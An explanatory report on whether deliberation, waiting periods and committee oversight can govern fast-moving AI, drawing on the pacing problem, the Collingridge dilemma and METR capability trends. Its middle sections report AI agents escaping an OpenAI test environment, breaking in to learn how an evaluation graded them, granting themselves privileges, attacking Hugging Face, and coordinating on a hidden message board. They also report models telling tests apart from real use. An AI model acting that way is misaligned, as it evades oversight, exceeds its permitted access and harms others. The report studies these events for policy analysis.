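# Can deliberation, measured pacing and committee oversight govern transformative AI, or are they too slow?

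## What the dispute is about

Open societies usually govern a new technology through public debate, laws passed a piece at a time and advice from expert committees, while humans make the final decisions about what the machines do. Lawyers, officials, researchers and the heads of AI companies disagree about whether this can work for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Defenders think this process is how societies catch their own mistakes, while critics think AI will change faster than the process can produce decisions.

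Most of the dispute can be illustrated with one case. A company finishes training a new model and finds that it can do most of the work of building the next one. Someone must decide whether to use it for that work. If they do, the next model may do still more of the work on the model after it. Researchers call this loop, in which AI systems help build better AI systems that then do the same, recursive self-improvement. Some of them expect it to produce an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less, and others expect it to run into limits. The decision comes before anyone can know who is right, which raises the questions of who makes it and how long they have.

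According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, was trying out a waiting period at the end of 2026. A waiting period is a fixed time after training during which a developer may not use a new model to build its successor. Under Anthropic's rule, when a model advances the state of the art, staff must wait 14 days after training ends before using it for research meant to make the next generation more capable. They may use it sooner for security and safety work if the company has judged it safe for internal use. Anthropic chose the length of the wait, judges which models the rule covers, and can drop the rule because it is voluntary.

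In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants part of that decision set by law. Under his proposal, the wait would grow to roughly 60 to 90 days, and a public agency could extend it. He also delayed the next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities, from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident caused the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and smaller research projects continued. He is an interested party, because Anthropic had listed its shares on the Nasdaq eleven days before the essay appeared, raising $81.3 billion, and a statutory wait would also bind its rivals.

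In fourteen days, a research team can run tests and a board can meet, but legislatures rarely write a statute that quickly. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, and negotiators were still disputing the text in December 2023, as Tekla Emborg recounted in *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), on Verfassungsblog. Ninety days might be enough for an agency with standing authority, which is legal power it can use without new legislation. An agency that first had to ask for that power would probably miss the deadline.

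### Terms and processes

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes over time. This helps lawmakers write rules that last, but makes it harder for developers to know in advance whether a rule will apply to them. As Emborg notes, the open letter of March 2023 instead set a fixed threshold, calling for a moratorium on training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.

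The wider vocabulary is unsettled. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, lists a dozen terms for the kind of AI that concerns the field, including "strong AI", "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence", and does not define the field by any one of them.

Incremental governance means governing in small, revisable steps and using the results of each step to correct the next. The political scientist Charles Lindblom wrote the classic defence of this approach. In practice, it relies on four processes.

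Public and legislative debate is the most familiar of them. ("Debate" here means people deliberating, not the AI training method of that name.) Expert committees include advisory panels, company boards and outside assessors. The most intrusive assessor is the embedded evaluator, who has nearly the same access inside an AI company as an employee; Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with some. Continuing human oversight means that people keep reviewing AI systems' work while it is under way and can stop it. Measured pacing, or pacing, means deliberately moderating when developers build AI above a given capability level, without stopping all development.

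Debate, committees and oversight take time, while pacing is supposed to provide it. A parliament that needs two years to act is not necessarily too slow, because someone might hold the technology back for that long. But unless companies do so unprompted, the decision to hold it back has to come from a debate or a committee, so pacing depends on these slow institutions acting in time at least once.

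The relevant quantity for any of these processes is response time, the time from a danger's appearance to a measure taking effect. It has four parts: noticing the danger, deciding what to do, implementing the decision, and waiting for the effect. An institution can be quick at one part and very poor at another. For example, a panel of specialists may notice a danger within a week but have no power to act on it. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a set measure if a set capability or event is observed, and it is meant to settle the decision before the danger arrives. Anthropic's statement that it will put off training again if its safeguards still fall short in January has roughly that form, though the company itself judges whether they do.

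Researchers track the technology's progress using time horizons and doubling times. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model can complete at a stated success rate. The doubling time is how long a measured capability, such as the time horizon, takes to double. The worry is that if a capability doubles twice while a legislature deliberates, the law it passes will address systems with a quarter of the measured capability of the ones companies are using by then.

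### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The worry that governance is too slow is older than modern AI. The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law and institutions that govern it. (This is different from pacing, which is one proposed remedy.) Later writers cite the statement of the problem in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, who had nanotechnology, biotechnology, robotics and the internet in mind.

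Gary Marchant, a legal scholar at Arizona State University, identifies two problems. The first is that legislators write laws as if circumstances won't change. His example is American air pollution law. In 1990 Congress set a series of increasingly strict requirements for areas with too much ozone, and tied them to the ozone limit then in force. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit regularly. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the requirements no longer matched it. Congress could have foreseen this from its own statute, without predicting any invention.

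The other is that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to react over recent decades, while the things they react to have sped up. In 2001 an American appeals court remarked that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry" when it ruled on Microsoft's conduct in the software market six years earlier.

In his introduction to the book by Marchant and colleagues, Andrew Askland argues that the gap matters and gives two reasons why the law should not wait until a technology is close to market. First, law applies principles to facts, so lawmakers who have not followed a technology from early on will apply good principles badly. Second, lawmakers who wait lose influence over the technology. Once other technical and economic systems depend on it, it is "locked in", and even a plainly better alternative may be out of reach.

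That second answer is half of the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge set out in 1980. Early on, when people can still control a technology, they know too little about its harms to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

The private car is the everyday example. In a town with forty cars, the council could limit exhaust emissions, but the air is clean and a councillor who proposed limits would have no evidence of harm. By the time the air is brown, car makers, garages, and voters who live twenty miles from their work all depend on cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes this as the normal sequence, in which millions of dirty cars come first and the cleanup second. The article's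 explanation is that the benefits of innovation tend to be foreseen, immediate and private, while the harms tend to be unforeseen, delayed and shared.

Still, the cleanup did happen. The same article argues that the record of the past several decades refutes the extreme reading of the dilemma, on which control always fails, and that regulators did best where a new technology caused harm in a familiar way. A new engine, for example, may still emit familiar pollutants. There are two reasons for caution in applying this record to AI. First, catching up late counts as success only if the damage stays gradual and reversible in the meantime. Second, the article places technologies with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined" capabilities among the hardest cases, and that description fits general-purpose AI.

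Collingridge used his dilemma to argue for flexible decisions. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes, in discussing AI, that he did not regard the dilemma as a reason to give up. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite it far more often than they engage with the rest of his work, much of which concerns ways around it, such as keeping several technical options open, favouring technologies that are easy to correct, and avoiding dependence on a few very large installations.

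The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma both result in late regulation, but slowing a technology down helps directly with the pacing problem and only sometimes with the dilemma. If harms become apparent only through wide use, a slower rollout delays their discovery along with the harms themselves, and regulators are no better placed to act. Extra time before release helps if testers can find the harms in that time, which is what Anthropic is betting on with its waiting period.

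### Three claims inside "too slow"

People who call deliberative governance too slow for AI may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

Some critics mean that these processes are too slow for AI at any pace of development. On this view, slower AI development would not help, because the problem lies in how legislatures and committees work. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) comes close to this view when it calls traditional deliberative processes "ill-equipped for the speed and complexity" of AI, a verdict that does not depend on any future acceleration. The strict claim goes further, since it also covers AI that develops much more slowly than today's. *Social Control of Technological Risks* provides evidence against it, describing decades of regulation that came late but was effective. Anyone who holds the strict claim has to explain why those successes do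 not carry over to AI, and the speed of AI cannot be the explanation, because the claim is supposed to hold even if AI develops slowly.

One view is that deliberation, measured pacing and committee oversight are too slow only if AI progress accelerates sharply. A body that meets quarterly would be useless if recursive self-improvement took off, but might manage otherwise. Dario Amodei comes closest to holding this view, though he does not put it in these terms. He rejects a halt or a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and argues that developers must now "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He proposes a waiting period that would give human researchers time to study each model before it helps to build another. This makes sense only if human scrutiny is good enough when given that time, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he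 calls the safety standard that Anthropic holds up to the industry "woefully inadequate". If the check itself is inadequate, extending it from 14 days to 90 would not fix it.

Another complaint is that the processes could be quick enough but nobody is using them properly. Emborg leans towards this view. She points to tools that European law already had or could easily have added: powers for the Commission to amend parts of the AI Act without repeating the full legislative procedure, and a central AI office able to order interim measures in an emergency. But she also thinks these tools probably fall short of the overhaul that political institutions need. Marchant takes the opposing view that delay is built into legislatures, agencies and courts and has been getting worse, so better use of the existing processes would not make them fast enough. His proposed repairs, which include faster rule-making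 and laws that expire unless renewed, would change the processes themselves.

Governments can be slow to act on AI even when they are paying attention to it. In *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*, Satariano and Kang describe a September meeting outside Brussels where AI dominated the agenda. Some of those present talked about economic gain and others about safety. The president of the European Commission and senior officials were there to prepare a speech on the bloc's priorities for the following year, 2027.

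The three claims are hard to separate because the same event can serve as evidence for all of them. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act dealt with AI built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. By Emborg's figures, ChatGPT then reached 100 million users in two months, while Facebook had taken four and a half years. In the last weeks of 2023, negotiators were arguing over whether to cover frontier models. One reader will conclude that legislators can never foresee what they are legislating about. Another will say that an ordinary technology would have left time for an amendment, and that this one spread abnormally fast. A third will ask why the draft gave the Commission so little power to update it. The dates alone cannot settle the matter without knowing how much of the time between 2021 and the end of 2023 was spent noticing the change, how much bargaining,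 and how much waiting for the next meeting.

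## The case for governing in small, reversible steps

Defenders of gradual governance can admit that legislatures and committees are slow. They argue that these institutions learn from small mistakes, and that nobody can foresee enough about a new technology to do better by planning.

Suppose a labour ministry worries that software used to rank job applications might discriminate, but doesn't know whether it does. The ministry starts by requiring large employers that use such software to publish, for one year, how often they reject equally qualified men and women. If the results show that women fare much worse, the ministry orders employers to test the software before using it. If the figures show nothing, or nobody reads the reports, it drops the rule. Whatever it decides becomes the starting point for another round.

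Officials have to predict very little in each round, and a wrong guess wastes only a year of paperwork. Changing one thing at a time also makes the results easier to interpret, since a ministry that changed ten rules at once would not know which of them had helped. But each round takes at least a year, however quickly the ministry makes decisions, because officials have to wait for the figures.

### Lindblom and Collingridge

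Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, argued that officials have little choice but to work in small steps. His example is an official who sets policy on inflation. To be fully rational, the official would have to list every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and decide how much of one to trade for another. He would then have to compare every possible policy, including abolishing markets and abolishing all public controls. Lindblom thought this "root" method workable only for very simple problems. In practice, the official takes one main goal, such as keeping prices level, lets a few others qualify it, and compares a handful of policies that differ only slightly. Lindblom called this the "branch" method, or successive limited comparisons.

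The branch method, which compares small variations on current policy, leaves most values out of the official's calculation. *Assessing incrementalism* recounts Lindblom's argument that every important interest has a watchdog, some group that will protest when a policy harms it. He expected officials to adjust in response, so that the system as a whole would take account of more than any one planner could. This argument is weaker for transformative AI, because the people a future accident would harm do not know they will be its victims and so cannot organise. Researchers or campaigners have to speak for them. The method also works best when conditions change little from year to year.

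Lindblom was concerned with how much officials can compare. Collingridge's advice to keep decisions flexible adds a concern with how hard they are to undo. A small step is not always reversible. A company can publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, in an afternoon, and nobody can then recall the copies. Suspending a whole class of products for a year is a much bigger step, but a government can lift the suspension.

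*Radical Optionality*, a recent paper in the same spirit, assumes that transformative AI may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, and that governments will oversee it in some form. It concludes that governments should concentrate on keeping their options open across many scenarios. This goes further than Collingridge's advice, because a government without technical staff or legal powers has few options to keep open, and it has to start acquiring that staff and those powers before it knows what it will need them for.

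### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known modern version of the gradualist case is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its effects will take decades to work through society. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean minor.

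The argument separates inventing new AI methods from developing products that use them, and both from adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Methods can improve suddenly, but adoption depends on how quickly habits, training and company structure change, which is why factories took decades to profit from electricity. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Developers of self-driving cars spent more than two decades improving their systems through repeated trials on real roads, because safety limited how far they could expand each trial.

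If that is right, governments have time to watch AI's effects and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor want them to use that time to build resilience, meaning society's capacity to take a shock and keep working. Many of the measures they suggest, such as technical expertise in government, early warning systems, and legal protection for whistleblowers, would help whatever AI turns out to be. They accept that regulation has a pacing problem even if adoption never speeds up, and offer resilience as a partial remedy.

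Other adoption figures look different. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, and that at least 700 million now use leading systems every week. Both sets of figures can be true, because one counts hours and the other counts people. Hours matter more for employment, but the number of users also matters because a single person can use AI to run a scam.

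The argument is most open to challenge where it says that the speed of progress in AI methods does not directly affect AI's impact, because benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. In July 2026 the public learned that AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools, had escaped from an isolated test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe hundreds of agents breaking in to find out how an evaluation was grading them. OpenAI was still testing these agents internally, so slow adoption by customers could not have limited the damage. The 2025 essay had also argued that organisations would let a system make consequential decisions only after it had behaved well in less critical settings. That is a sensible account of how organisations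 grant access, but it does not cover agents that take access without permission, as these did.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already made a similar concession about human attackers in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), noting that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and slow adoption supports only their argument about jobs and the economy.

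They have kept the framework since 2025 but now state its limits more openly. The original essay rejected scenarios of very fast takeoff. By July 2026, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, had told machine-learning researchers that the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, wrote that institutions stabilise society but need serious reform, and that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. They still doubt that AI can do open-ended research, because expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced in their tests. That evidence comes from two case studies, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve.

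Critics dispute the conclusion drawn from slow adoption more than the evidence for it. The forum post *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is fair. Slow adoption has given officials time so far, but they need a separate reason to expect it to continue.

### The evidence dilemma

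Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for officials who have to decide now. AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Officials who act early may entrench a measure that does not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm.

This resembles the Collingridge dilemma, except that the rule can become entrenched as well as the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor give examples of how a rule can miss its target. A law that classes all hiring software as "high-risk" covers both a program that rejects applicants and one that only turns scanned letters into text. If a law divides decisions only into fully automated and not fully automated, it gives employers no reason to try new forms of oversight in between. Such a rule may be hard to remove once firms have paid to comply,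 since some will want their competitors to pay too.

The case for reversible steps applies to regulation as much as to technology. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes a procedure in which public bodies would classify each use of AI partly by how easily they could reverse its errors, set triggers in advance for stricter controls, and review the arrangements on a fixed cycle, perhaps every three or six months. Xavier acknowledges that the framework is untested. Because it classifies uses, it is also poorly suited to dangers that arise while a developer is still testing a model.

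### When trial and error works

A government can learn by trial and error only if harm becomes visible early, society survives it, it can be corrected faster than it spreads, and somebody is free to correct it. The ministry's hiring software and an AI system that escapes its operators' control are both useful tests of these conditions. Suppose the software marks down applicants with gaps in their careers and so rejects many mothers.

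Even this familiar kind of harm is hard to see. A rejected applicant knows about one rejection and cannot tell bias from bad luck, so the pattern appears only when someone collects many decisions. Errors are easier to detect in hospitals, because doctors find out which of their patients developed sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *AI as Normal Technology* reports that a sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic did well in internal validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. An employer never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job, so the ministry has to require records.

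An escaped system can stay hidden for months. CBS News's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* describes a message board that OpenAI agents started on an obscure German wiki in May 2026. Outside researchers found it months later, when it held roughly 18,000 messages. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites two more incidents that came to light late, a May incident involving the software repository RubyGems and a June breach of an Australian government health portal, and warns that limits in the European reporting duty could leave similar events unreported. Tests before release may not make up for this. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed.

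The hiring software does lasting damage to some of the people it rejects, and a later correction will not give them back the lost years. But society survives these errors, and the courts, the ministry and the employers can still correct them for the next applicants. Society also survived the escapes of 2026, and a gradualist can reasonably call them warnings that did limited harm, the kind the method depends on. The disagreement is about whether people could still learn from the escape of a more capable system.

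Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system disastrously acts against its developers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth, until further measurements settled the question. But astronomers could measure the asteroid without risk of bringing it closer, whereas researchers learn about advanced AI partly by running it, and at OpenAI the test environment failed to contain it.

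The two examples differ most clearly in speed. Bias in hiring spreads over months or years, as more employers buy the software and more people apply for jobs. The supplier can withdraw the software with one update, and employers can go back to reading applications. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and some 700 took part in the attack. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* describes how agents can adapt and coordinate at machine speed while human institutions investigate afterwards. A quarterly review cannot stop an attack under way, though it may make the next test environment safer.

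Financial regulators have faced a milder form of this problem. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, they introduced circuit breakers that halt trading automatically. The regulators still took their time to learn from the crash and choose a remedy, but afterwards trading could be halted without a meeting. This approach needs a signal that a machine can detect, and a falling share price is much easier to define than an AI system behaving badly.

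Finally, somebody has to be free to act on what they learn. An employer can stop using biased software, though less easily once it has dismissed the staff who used to read applications. If the employer prefers to save money, a regulator or court can force it to stop. With the OpenAI agents, the company had most of the information and control. Researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, saw limited records for six days. Agents had also given themselves greater privileges in software that OpenAI hosted and had attacked the company's internal networks, but outside the period the researchers could examine. This is worrying for anyone relying on correction, because an AI system that takes over its operators' infrastructure may also take over the means of stopping it.

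The hiring software can meet all of these conditions if a government is willing to collect data and act on it. The escaped system does badly on visibility and speed, and how it would do on survival is unknown. It is difficult to sort AI systems in advance into those that are safe to govern by trial and error and those that are not, because the same general-purpose model can rank applications for one customer and run with network access for another.

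### Consultation without time or openness

Gradual governance also assumes that people have time to deliberate and can find out what developers are doing. *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), from Arizona State University's Future of Being Human initiative, examines what happens if neither is true, using *AI 2027* as its test case. In that scenario, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI systems rapidly improve themselves while companies and states race each other in secret.

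The frameworks under test belong to "responsible innovation", an approach that researchers and European funding bodies developed in the 2010s. It asks innovators to anticipate consequences, include the people affected, question their own assumptions and change course in response. Anticipation should suit fast-moving AI, since writing scenarios like *AI 2027* is a form of it. The other parts are harder to apply, because a public consultation cannot steer a technology whose capabilities jump every month, and participants cannot discuss breakthroughs that companies and governments keep secret. The analysis concludes that responsible innovation is "insufficient alone".

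According to the cover, OpenAI's o1 and Deep Research tools prepared the document, and Andrew Maynard, who directs the initiative, reviewed and edited it. It is better read as an argument than as a source of facts. The argument is also conditional. *AI 2027* assumes speed and secrecy, so the failure of consultation in that scenario cannot show that real AI development will be fast and secret. The observation about secrecy doesn't depend on the scenario, though, since two nonprofits with six days of limited records already had less openness than consultation requires.

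The analysis also mentions President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers of the most advanced models to share safety test results with the government. A new administration revoked it in early 2025. This is awkward for advocates of reversible rules, because if officials can easily correct a rule, their successors can easily abolish it, even if nobody has learned anything in the meantime.

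The stronger measures the analysis suggests include treaties that cap computing power, an international watchdog and emergency moratoria. Some of these would take longer to set up than the consultations they are meant to supplement.

### The costs of drastic early action

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that drastic measures can be hard to reverse too. In their May 2026 essay, they call a government intervention more "extraordinary" the more it restricts people because of anticipated harm, burdens those who did not cause the harm, or bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Such a measure may sometimes be right, but it needs a stronger justification.

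They mainly worry that controls on AI would escalate. States could control nuclear weapons to some extent because these require enriched uranium, but the techniques for building AI are widely known, and they estimate that rivals can match the leading models within months. A government that wanted to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would have to restrict openly released models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps what researchers may publish. Each new technology with dangerous uses would lead to calls for similar controls, and temporary measures could permanently expand state power.

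The history Kapoor and Narayanan cite is mixed. American surveillance powers expanded after terrorists began using dynamite, but the courts and the executive eventually rolled back restrictions on encryption software. A drastic measure is therefore not always permanent, though encryption developers were bound by the restrictions until then. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept some milder steps, since they think that evaluating models before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

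They acknowledge a weakness in their own alternative, resilience. It requires legislatures to allocate money and many agencies to work together, and they describe the American federal government as poor at both. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency and auditing. A critic who thinks institutions are too slow to regulate AI will expect them to be too slow to build resilience as well. The gradualist can answer that improving hospital computer security or the screening of synthetic DNA orders is useful even when it comes late, and that each hospital can act without waiting for the others.

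Open model releases pose a harder problem. The 2025 essay recommends them as one way to promote competition, while staying ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected. It also acknowledges that nobody can control the further spread of an openly released model. A government that changes its policy can therefore restrict future releases but cannot take back existing ones.

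## How far AI can move while a decision is being made

Gradual correction works only if it arrives before the technology has changed too much. How much the technology changes in that time depends on how long the institution takes to respond and how quickly the capability it is concerned about doubles.

Suppose a new model is good at finding security flaws in hospital software. Two months pass before anyone outside the company notices. Legislators take nine months to pass a law requiring developers to test for this skill, a regulator needs five more to write the tests and hire people to run them, and the companies take another two to comply. The whole response takes 18 months. If the skill doubles every four months, it will have doubled four and a half times by then, to about 23 times its starting level.

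If L is the response time and D is the doubling time, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) before the measure takes effect:

| Response time | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.2 |
| 90 days | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 18 months | 6 | 23 | 512 |
| 40 months | 52 | about 1,000 | about 1 million |

Researchers have reported doubling times of seven months and four months for the length of software tasks AI can complete. The two-month column is hypothetical and shows what would happen if progress were twice as fast as the four-month rate.

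The growth in capability during each delay multiplies the growth during the others. In the hospital example, capability grows almost fivefold during the nine months of legislating and almost fivefold again during the other nine months. Saving four months in noticing, deciding, implementing or waiting halves the total growth. An official with standing authority could skip the legislative stage and face a model about five times as capable instead of 23 times. That authority would help much less if the company had kept the skill to itself for a year.

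Halving AI's doubling time squares the factor by which an institution falls behind while making a decision, so an institution that was 23 times behind would be more than 500 times behind, even if it took no longer to decide.

Some measures still work after capability has grown by a large factor. A duty to report break-ins applies just as well to a model that is 23 times as capable. But if the law lists particular tests for models to pass, those tests may be far too easy by the time anyone runs them. The calculation is most worrying for measures that have to match the capability they deal with, such as security standards.

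### What the doubling times measure

Most of the doubling times in this debate come from METR, one of the nonprofits that investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete a set of tasks, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from how long a task took the professionals. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which that chance is 50%.

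METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The model always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The figure measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can run unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

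The doubling time depends on the period and the tasks chosen. METR (2026), in a note on the method's limitations, puts the long-run trend at one doubling every six to seven months. Progress since 2024 has been faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time of 89 days for that period, against 109 days with an older set of tasks, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. Because growth compounds, these differences matter. Over an 18-month response, a capability that doubled every 89 days would grow about 70-fold, three times as much as one that doubled every four months.

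Still, the doubling times are more reliable than the individual horizons. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. An error that changes every horizon by the same proportion leaves the doubling time unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

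Errors distort the trend more when they affect new models more than old ones. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) describes a correction that cut recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. METR warns that such modelling choices matter more as models master most of the available tasks.

This is why METR has warned on its tracker since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. The warning also limits what readers can infer from the table. A 16-hour horizon that grew 23-fold would correspond to more than two months of full-time human work, and one that grew a thousandfold to about eight years. In its note, METR calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". Its tasks are self-contained, while people mostly do months-long projects together, so nobody can say whether a three-year horizon would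 mean working alone for three years or working with regular feedback from a manager.

The doublings are not equal steps either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

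Above all, an AI system that can do longer tasks is not necessarily more dangerous. A system that could do a company's bookkeeping for a year would have a very long horizon and might harm nobody, while someone trying to make a pathogen might need help with only one difficult step. Horizons also vary by kind of work. According to METR's note, they are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take over, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take people longer to fix. Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that even an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability only on the kinds of task in the test.

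Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the charts also exaggerate the pace of practical progress. He uses figures OpenAI and Google have released on AI in their own offices, where the work is messier than METR's tasks and the horizons are much shorter. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Four months is short, and comparable figures from Anthropic are missing. But if the pattern holds, institutions have more time than the table suggests, at least for dangers that require AI to handle messy work.

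### Signs that progress is speeding up

In November 2026 METR published a report on how much Anthropic's own AI was speeding up its research. METR's staff had worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though they considered that share very uncertain.

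Employees polled on Slack thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR largely discounted this because respondents had put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

The public cannot check the report properly because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material, removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, according to METR. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. METR adds that its main measure covers tasks that are easy to check, which may overstate the real improvement. It also says progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. The finding is evidence that progress has accelerated, but it is hard to say by how much.

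The measure was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could have seen one jump, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration became clear only when the company's unreleased models were included. A regulator who relies on public models would therefore take longer to notice it. The speed-up surprised even close observers such as the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

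On 20 November, METR's next publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presented more mixed results from new tests of public models. According to Newsroom America, the tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

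Developers can train a model by trial and error on millions of problems when a computer can check the answers, as it often can in coding and mathematics. It is harder to train a model to choose promising research directions, because it may take months to find out whether a choice was good. How far AI can speed up its own development depends on how much of the work can be checked quickly.

### The feedback loop

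*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) explains how an acceleration in AI progress could reinforce itself. Its co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, companies with a stake in the answer. The paper treats AI systems that can do research as a workforce that grows whenever a new system is better at research or cheaper to run. It focuses on software because a company can deploy an improved model almost at once, while factories and data centres take years to build.

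This workforce could be enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce, each day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would cover a day's work by 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction and assume that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's.

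More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because good ideas get harder to find. Tom Davidson illustrated this in a 2023 talk at Anthropic. In his example, one AI researcher writes three papers in three months, and the findings make it possible to run two copies of it on the same hardware. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish in two months, so progress speeds up even though the research has become harder. If it takes eight papers, they need four months, and progress slows down. At six papers, twice the original number, the pace stays the same.

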